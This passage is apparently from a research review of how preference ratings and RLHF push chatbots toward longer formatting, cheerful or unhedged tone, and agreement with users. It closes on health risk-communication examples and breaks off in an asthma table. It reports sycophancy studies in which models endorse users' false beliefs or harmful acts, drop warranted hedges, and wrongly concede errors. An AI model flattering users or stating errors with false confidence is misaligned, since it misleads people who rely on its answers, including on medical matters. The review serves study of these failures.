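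That goes too far, because two models that are equally good on average can still give answers of very different quality to the same question, and the better answer may also be longer or better organised. Liu's results also suggest that part of the apparent preference for length reflects ability, since the coefficient for word count was 76% smaller in the close contests.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting a ranking for style brings it closer to models' measured abilities. They compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 for the ranking adjusted for everything. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that the adjusted rankings measure ability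 better. They also don't show that the formatting was useful, because such benchmarks don't measure how easy an answer is to read.

An experiment could settle the question by showing voters the same content in randomly chosen layouts. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them in September 2026. To test the effect of length, the experiment would need two kinds of longer answer, one with added information and one with padding.

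### Signs that ratings are distorting the format

A developer doesn't have to wait for such an experiment to notice a problem. Several signs are cheap to check:

- Answers get longer and contain more lists and bold text as training goes on, while accuracy on questions with known answers stays flat or falls. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who found that DPO improved their results with human judges but worsened their benchmark scores.
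- The reward model gives a different score when the formatting is the only thing that changes. Developers can strip the bold text from a few hundred responses and score both versions. With 200 pairs, a preference for one version of up to about 57% could be due to chance, but 90% could not.
- In the training data, one format wins nearly every time it appears in only one of the two responses. Developers should count these pairs separately for each format, because an overall average can hide a rare one such as emoji.
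- The model improves on tests with an AI judge but not with human voters, or its lead over the previous version shrinks sharply under style control. The second result doesn't prove that the extra formatting is useless, so someone still has to read the answers.
- Simple questions get elaborate layouts. If someone asks only for the risk of inheriting a disease and the one-in-five figure comes under the third heading, the format is getting in the way.

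## Warmth, cheerfulness and confidence

A program can count headings and emoji but not warmth, so researchers who study tone across thousands of votes usually have an AI model label each response. Their results therefore depend on the model's labels as well as on the voters.

### Cheerfulness on Arena

Arena extended its style control to cover tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to sort responses into five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena instructed the model to judge only the chatbot's manner, so a calm answer about a fatal disease should count as neutral. It then added these labels and the number of emoji to the regression it already used to control for length and formatting.

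With the new controls, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. When Arena ran the regression without the formatting features, positive tone still had a strong positive effect, and neutral and negative tones had a negative effect.

Arena also published win rates by tone without these adjustments. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative responses beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask for rudeness with prompts such as "Roast me".

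*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a more detailed analysis of about 85,000 English-language Arena contests, finds a much weaker taste for cheerfulness. An AI model labelled each response's sentiment and classified its confidence as assertive ("You should do X"), tentative ("This might help") or neutral. The regression estimated each model's overall quality, adjusted for length, formatting and readability, and let tastes differ between voters. A second version also let tastes vary with the prompt.

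The table converts the coefficients into the chance that a voter with average tastes picks a response over an otherwise identical neutral one.

| Tone of the response | Same tastes for every prompt | Tastes vary with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 55% | 51% |
| Negative | 49% | 42% |
| Assertive | 47% | 49% |
| Tentative | 45% | 45% |

In the second version, the preference for positive responses nearly vanishes and a preference against negative ones appears. Requests like "Roast me" may explain why the preference against negative responses didn't show up in the first version, because a few prompts where rude responses are preferred can hide a preference against them elsewhere.

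Voters also disagree about cheerfulness. Caoui's estimate of how much their preferences vary implies that about 45% would choose the neutral response over the positive one. They agree more about hedging, with roughly 80% preferring a neutral response to a tentative one.

### Why the estimates differ

Arena's 64% partly reflects differences between models. In Caoui's data, the share of positive responses rose from 12% in summer 2024 to 18% in spring and summer 2025, while the models also improved in other ways. A cheerful response was therefore more likely to come from a newer, better model. Caoui's regression removes that advantage. Arena's figure also covers only the most cheerful of its five levels, whereas Caoui groups all positive responses together.

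*Preference learning in shades of gray* reports the smallest estimate, a correlation of 0.017 between positive sentiment and raters' choices. But raters can have a noticeable preference even when the correlation is this small, if the two responses in most pairs have the same tone. Suppose 15% of responses are positive, and exactly one response is positive in 20% of pairs. If the positive response wins 55% of those pairs, the correlation is only about 0.03. Even at Arena's 64%, it would be 0.08.

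The study also used different data, HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 preference pairs that Anthropic released in 2022. It reports average lengths of 956 characters for chosen texts and 940 for rejected ones, which suggests that it measured whole conversations. The two conversations in a pair are usually identical until the last reply, so measuring all the text would shrink any difference in tone. An emotion classifier still found slightly more joy and love in the chosen texts and slightly more anger in the rejected ones.

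Caoui's second version is probably the best guide to an ordinary request. It suggests that voters on average care little about extra cheer but mark down negative and tentative answers. But it measures quality per model rather than per response, so it can't show that tone is the reason. A tentative answer may lose because it contains less information.

### How a dislike of hedging produces confident answers

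A hedge is sometimes the only warning that an answer may be wrong, so training a model not to hedge can do more harm than training it to be cheerful. A small difference in reward is also enough to remove most hedges. Caoui reports a gap of 0.215 between neutral and tentative responses. If a reward model learned that gap and the policy started with equal shares of each, training to the optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would make 90% of the answers neutral.

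Ideally, hedging would lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so that the assistant learned to hedge when it was unsure. This requires raters to notice errors. Suppose a hedge lowers the score by 0.2 points when the rater believes the answer and raises it by 0.2 when the rater knows the answer is wrong. If one rater in five spots the error, hedging a wrong answer changes its average score by 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.12, so the assistant would score higher by stating the wrong answer without a hedge.

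Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in four public preference datasets. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Phrases that stress certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So the raters preferred plain statements to both kinds of phrase, and they liked hedges least.

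The researchers also tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these datasets. They used it to score opening phrases in replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged would mean that raters almost always prefer the plain version, yet in the datasets they chose hedged texts only 9% less often. The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' bias, but scores for short openings may be a poor guide to scores for full answers.

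Plain wording is enough to make people trust an answer, so an assistant that merely stops hedging will sound sure of everything. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the beginnings of answers to trivia questions and decided whether to rely on them or look the answer up. They relied on plain and emphatic openings about 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10%.

Leng and colleagues (2024) later attached confidence ratings to complete answers and found that reward models were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, also describes a bias towards high-certainty responses in a model trained with DPO.

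The bias persists in much better reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the Skywork model used in Rufus-Air. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions from four benchmarks. When X was wrong, all five models tended to score the direct version higher. When X was right, adding the hedge reduced the models' accuracy at picking X over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average.

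Much of this bias seems to have a simple form inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's activations for hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct ones. They then removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the model behaved roughly as a developer would want. It still favoured direct wording on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but favoured hedged wording where it had ranked them wrongly.

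Raters don't always punish hedging, since the written instructions for InstructGPT seem to have led them to reward too much of it.

### Training models to be warm

The most direct test of whether warmth affects accuracy is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). The study began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses. GPT-4o rewrote every response to sound warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language, under instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same.

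The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They used the versions saved after two passes through the data, when warmth had levelled off. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

Each original model and its warm version then answered questions from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical knowledge) and Disinfo (resistance to conspiracy theories). The warm models' error rates were higher on all four, by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 5.4 on Disinfo, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on MedQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for model and question set.

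The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example in a summary with the same title. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models say the idea is a hoax. A warm model called coughing "an interesting response" and said it could sometimes bring relief.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling or an attitude towards the chatbot, and some stated a wrong answer as the user's belief.

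| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a larger figure, a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 points. The article doesn't explain how this range was calculated, and most of its averages are near or below 10 points. The range probably describes particular combinations of model, question set and added text, which can be far above the average. For example, instructing Qwen-32b to be warm reduced its accuracy by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief, even though instructions generally had a weaker effect than training. For a plain question, 7.43 points is the better summary, and it is still large. The average relative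 increase in errors across the four question sets was 60%.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points.

The strongest control was a set of cold models. The researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the responses rewritten in a direct and unemotional style. Error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself explain the warm models' errors, at least in larger models.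 The warm and cold texts may still differ in more than warmth. For example, the researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites against the originals, and some of the others may have stated facts less precisely.

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on rewritten text, without preference pairs or a reward model. It therefore shows that warmth and accuracy can be linked, but not that human ratings caused the link. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Models may learn the link from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness.

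### A reply, and attempts to keep the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the *Nature* study never trained a model on the original responses. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original responses in 15,870 conversations from the same source, and trained other copies of the models on warm rewrites.

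They then tried to avoid the damage with 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every response warmly. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when users made mistaken claims, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

The table averages the results across the three models. Accuracy covers TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. The empathy score, which averaged 3.66 before training, is an AI judge's rating of answers to counselling questions.

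| Training data | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in empathy score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, original responses | −6.3 | −0.50 |
| Conversations, warm rewrites | −5.9 | +0.60 |
| Matched tasks, all warm | −0.6 | −0.05 |
| Matched tasks, tone varies by task | −1.9 | −0.04 |

The first two rows support the objection. Training on the original responses reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones, so warmth did no additional harm in these models. But the result doesn't invalidate the *Nature* study's cold control, which involved much larger models and less data. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which give a warm model less room to elaborate and end up agreeing with a myth. Training the same models on original, warm and cold responses would help settle the disagreement.

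With the matched data, the all-warm version kept its accuracy but didn't become more empathetic on the measure in the last column. Shi and colleagues also scored the models on other questions with six empathy evaluators, four that they had trained themselves and two general AI judges. The warm-trained models came first in 17 of 18 comparisons, though some of the gains were tiny. The all-warm version lost an average of 15 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, while the version with varied tone gained 2. That test has only 125 questions, and its results varied widely between models.

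Instructions may be an easier way to get warmth where it helps. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time, its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. Of the prompts they tried, the one telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts produced its highest TriviaQA score. Llama-3.1-8B responded differently, and its mathematics improved with the always-warm prompt, so a developer would have to test each model.

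Shi and colleagues rewarded warmth directly, as a reward model might, in only one of their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using reinforcement learning, with a reward centred on empathy plus terms for length and response quality. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. They call the result preliminary because it comes from a single training run, and suggest trying a reward that scores empathy and correctness together.

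## Agreement with the user

An assistant can disagree warmly or agree coldly. Suppose the person whose mother had the inherited disease writes, "I take after my father, so my risk is only about one in twenty." An assistant could reply, "I can see why that would be a comfort, but taking after your father doesn't change the risk, which is one in five." This reply corrects the mistake kindly. "Yes, approximately one in twenty" has no warmth, but it is sycophantic because it agrees with the user's false claim.

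The assistant is often right to agree with the user. If the user had said one in five, the assistant should have agreed, and raters should have rewarded it. A study of sycophancy therefore has to check whether the user was right as well as whether the assistant agreed.

### What predicted raters' choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided the first detailed evidence that human ratings encourage agreement. It first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta deferred to users. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

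To see whether ratings could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

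Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, though an authoritative manner mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Any one feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses. A response that endorses a user's false belief gains from agreeing with the user and loses from being untruthful, and which effect is usually larger can't be determined from the regression.

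Training can enlarge even a small advantage of six points. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. If a policy initially gave two answers equally often, and they differed only in whether they agreed with the user, training it to the optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would make it give the agreeing answer 92% of the time.

### Convincing errors and honest corrections

Sharma and colleagues next compared answers that agreed with the user against answers that were true. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that going out in the cold with wet hair causes colds, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Each prompt had three possible answers. One only corrected the user, another also explained the correction, and the third agreed with the misconception and argued for it convincingly.

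The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than it seems, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 drafts according to another reward model. When the corrections included an explanation, Claude 2's reward model usually preferred them, though it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

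Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues expected the crowdworkers to be more reliable than the users themselves, because they had not written the prompts and did not necessarily hold the mistaken beliefs.

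Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses made one model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what they wanted to hear. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it.

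### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why optimisation can either increase or decrease agreement with the user. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient β in the formulas below, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for a response that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(*r*/β) over the starting policy's responses. The new rate of agreement is therefore the starting policy's average of A × exp(*r*/β)/Z. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of A, leaves a covariance:

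change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(*r*/β)) / Z

Training increases agreement exactly when this covariance is positive. If every response either agrees with the user or corrects them, the covariance is positive when the agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(*r*/β) than the correcting ones.

The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose the policy agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user the other half. Every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections are clumsy and score 0, while the tenth is excellent and scores 2. This example is modeled on one in the paper's appendix.

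| KL coefficient β | Average weight, agreeing | Average weight, correcting | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1/3 | 20 | 41 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 49 million | under 0.1% |

Mild optimisation makes this assistant more sycophantic because agreeing answers score higher on average. Strong optimisation makes it less sycophantic because the policy shifts towards the excellent correction, which scores highest. If corrections score higher on average but a few flattering answers score exceptionally high, strong optimisation can instead increase agreement. Best-of-N works in much the same way, but its weights depend on a response's rank among the policy's responses instead of on exp(*r*/β).

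The starting policy's confidence also matters, but a low initial rate of agreement with the false belief prevents the problem only when optimisation is weak. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the problem is effectively eliminated when the policy almost never endorses the false belief, because there is little agreement to amplify. However, if agreeing answers score 0.85 higher and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, a policy that starts out agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 98% of the time.

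### Where the bias comes from

In this analysis, optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but can't create one, so the researchers traced the bias to the ratings. The reward model can learn to favour agreement or correction only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Comparing two answers that both agree shows which is better, but not whether raters prefer agreement.

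If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer when they compare the two. Log-odds give lopsided results extra weight. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth because the user's error is blatant. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all the votes, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores correcting answers slightly higher on average.

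The proofs assume unlimited ratings and a reward model that can give any response any score. They also treat each prompt separately. A real reward model generalises between prompts, so it could learn to favour agreement from prompts where the user is right, and then also favour it where the user is wrong.

### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models favour agreement. They used questions Sharma and colleagues had released, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

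The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

The researchers next applied best-of-N to a different model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the rest, which were the majority. Both changes were in the predicted direction. A version of the same model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the supervised one, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about training in general.

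The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would seem to favour agreement. Agreeing with the user is also not a failure in some cases, since one type of prompt has the user suggest the correct answer and one example asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

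### How often ratings favour the wrong kind of agreement

A newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three sets of human preferences and separated users who were right from users who were wrong. An AI model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. In checks on 398 examples, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

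The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was. Community Alignment is a dataset with raters in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
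| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties. Where the responses differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for responses that agreed with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter.

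They do weaken it, but the study examined ratings without training a model on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may favor agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on their ratings may still learn that agreement is rewarded.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem, because a rubric can equate a supportive tone with agreement. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, with instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness still rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position.

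The researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 others that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts when trained on the first group, 36.9% when trained on the second, and 37.9% when trained with a neutral judge. These differences are small, given that the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

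Developers can evidently remove most of this behaviour through training. On the same test, 14 well-known models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end.

### Advice about conflicts with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied questions that can't be settled by looking up a fact, such as whether a user treated a friend badly. They counted how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

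| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceitful or illegal acts | – | 47% |

The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". According to Stanford's summary of the research (2026), this figure covers the first two sets of prompts. It appears to be a difference in percentage points, roughly the average of 48 and 51. On requests for advice, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

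The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when there are no bins. GPT-4o took the poster's side and started with their intentions.

The percentages leave out responses that took no explicit side, and the typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The Reddit comparison also uses only posts where the community blamed the author, so people score 0% by design. A model that picked sides at random would score about 50%, close to the actual 51%, so that result alone doesn't show whether models favour the user or have poor moral judgement.

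### What agreement does to the person asking

The study also included three experiments that don't depend on those comparisons, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and then read an AI response. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. In each experiment, some participants received responses that endorsed their behaviour and others received responses that didn't.

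The table gives the effect of the endorsing responses, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated the response's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" adviser | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Participants' own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

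The last column is relevant to training. People rated the endorsing responses, which left them less willing to apologise or put things right, 9 to 15% higher in quality, and said they were more likely to come back for advice. A developer who optimised for such ratings would be rewarding the endorsement. The effect also appeared in messages to the other person in the conflict, where 75% of participants who had received the critical responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the endorsing ones.

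The first experiment separated tone from content. Participants read either an endorsing or a critical response, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style didn't significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change the effect of endorsement on either outcome. Making a sycophantic assistant sound more clinical would therefore probably not protect its users.

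"No significant effect" doesn't rule out a modest one. Style did slightly change how endorsement affected trust in the adviser's integrity, with a margin of error of more than half a point either way. The result also applies only to readers, so training can still link tone and agreement in models. Ibrahim and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to be warm made them more likely to endorse false beliefs.

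In the second experiment, participants trusted a response less when told an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of warning label with no label, and found that the labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from critical responses persuading people that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often read supposedly neutral responses as tacit approval.

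### The dispute over the human baseline

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the comparison with people. Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat one another in ordinary life, where they also flatter each other (quoted in a blog post, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis 2026).

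In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict, and the result held when they used paid crowdworkers instead of Reddit users. It is still unclear whether friends would side with the user more or less often than strangers.

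Meng's objection is a good reason not to treat 49 points as a fixed measure of excess agreement, since friends may well be more indulgent than Reddit users. But the objection doesn't apply to the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI response with each other.

Meng called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preference. This is too general, because on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models favoured responses that corrected the user, and optimising for their scores reduced sycophancy.

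### Do people reward agreement more when they rate their own conversations?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses. Independent raters may favour an agreeable answer because it seems supportive, but the person who wrote the prompt has a further reason to favour it, because it confirms what they already believe.

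Who rates the answers could determine whether a reward model learns to favour agreement or correction. Suppose 80% of people who hold a mistaken belief prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the raters are independent and one in five holds the belief, 40% of them will prefer the agreeing answer (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), and the reward model will learn to favour correction. If the believers rate the answers to their own prompts, 80% will prefer the agreeing answer, and the reward model will learn to favour agreement.

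The evidence is mixed on whether people favor agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters do rate answers to their own prompts, and they showed by far the strongest preference among the three datasets for agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also took the role of the user, but they showed only a slight preference for agreement with such claims. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, which may affect the results.

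In the *Science* experiments, endorsement raised quality ratings less when people discussed their own conflict than when they imagined someone else's. The conjecture might suggest the opposite, but the experiments differed in other ways. Outsiders had blamed the author in the imagined conflicts, while participants in the live chat may often have been in the right.

It matters whether people rate agreement with their own mistaken beliefs more highly than independent raters do, because thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. Such buttons played a part in the ChatGPT update of April 2025. A direct test would have the person who wrote each prompt and an independent rater judge the same two answers, written in the same tone, one agreeing with the writer's mistaken belief and one correcting it.

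## Gentle advice or alarming statistics: the health example

A rater who picks a gentle health answer over a frightening one may be right, because some true statistics scare people into bad decisions. In other cases, fear gets someone to hospital in time. The difference in tone is the same in both cases, so a reward model can learn when gentleness helps only if raters can tell these cases apart.

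### When the alarming statistic misleads

In October 1995, the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein compared with older pills. Doctors, pharmacists and health officials received 190,000 letters about the warning, the media reported it, and many women stopped taking the pill.

"Doubled" accurately described the studies behind the warning. According to *Statistical illiteracy undermines informed shared decision making* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2008), about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. That is a relative increase of 100%, but an absolute increase of 1 in 7,000. A relative risk leaves out how common the problem was to begin with, so "doubled" would also describe a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 women in 7,000.

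*Risk Communication*, a reference entry by the same two psychologists, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, gives fuller figures. Clots affected about 2 in 20,000 women who took no pill, 3 on the older pills, 6 on the newer ones and 12 in pregnancy. A woman who gave up the newer pill out of fear and became pregnant therefore doubled her risk. In the following year, the UK had about 26,000 more conceptions and 13,600 more abortions. Abortions rose by almost 9%, after falling in previous years.

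Gigerenzer (2009) argues in *Making sense of health statistics* that reporting the absolute risk would have prevented the 1995 panic. That can't be tested, but the relative figure alone was clearly a poor basis for deciding whether to stop taking the pill.

The doubling has held up better than the absolute figures. Later data summarised by the Guttmacher Institute put the risk at 37 to 41 clots per 100,000 women a year on the newer pills and 20 to 23 on the older ones. The Harding Center for Risk Literacy's *Contraception with the combined oral contraceptive pill*, a patient guide last updated in 2019, gives 9 to 12 per 10,000 for pills containing the hormones named in the 1995 warning, and 5 to 7 for the older ones. On the guide's figures, the extra risk is about three times what the 1995 studies suggested. An assistant that quoted "1 in 7,000" today would be using the right kind of statistic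 but could still be too reassuring.

Suppose someone has just read that their pill doubles the risk of clots, and asks whether to stop taking it. The sample answers below use the 2019 figures, plus the figure for women not on the pill from a fact box by the Harding Center for Risk Literacy (2020).

| Kind of answer | Sample |
|---|---|
| Alarming | "It's true. Pills like yours double the risk of blood clots, which can kill you if they reach your lungs." |
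| Soothing | "Please don't worry. Clots are very rare, and millions of women take this pill without any trouble. Your doctor will be happy to talk it through." |
| Gentle and specific | "That would worry anyone, so here are the numbers behind it. Of 10,000 women who take a pill like yours for a year, about 9 to 12 get a clot. On the older pills it's 5 to 7, and with no pill it's about 2. Pregnancy carries a higher risk than the pill, so don't just stop. Ask your doctor soon whether an older pill would suit you. If your leg becomes swollen and painful, or you're suddenly short of breath, get emergency help." |

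Raters would be right to prefer the soothing answer to the alarming one, because it is less likely to make someone stop their contraception without a replacement. But they would also be rewarding an answer that gives no figures. The last answer is as gentle as the soothing one and lets the reader judge the risk.

Requiring a statistic wouldn't be enough, because a statistic can be misleadingly reassuring as easily as misleadingly alarming. *Risk Communication* shows that, on the 1995 figures, switching back to an older pill prevents a clot in 3 women in 20,000, which can be described as either halving the risk of a clot or raising the number of women without one by 0.015%.

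Statistics that are easier to understand can also calm people without leaving anything out. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, carried a 30 to 50% risk of sexual problems. Many thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their sexual encounters. They were much less afraid when they heard that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients have a problem.

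Unlike the pill user's figure, the "one in five" risk for the person whose mother had the inherited disease is already an absolute risk, so Response B can't be defended on the grounds that the figure would have misled them. An assistant could make the figure easier to understand by saying that about 20 of every 100 people in their position get the disease and 80 don't.

### When a soothing answer hides an emergency

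Now suppose someone with asthma is wheezing and has used their rescue inhaler four times without relief. They need emergency care now.

| Kind of answer | Sample |
|---|---|
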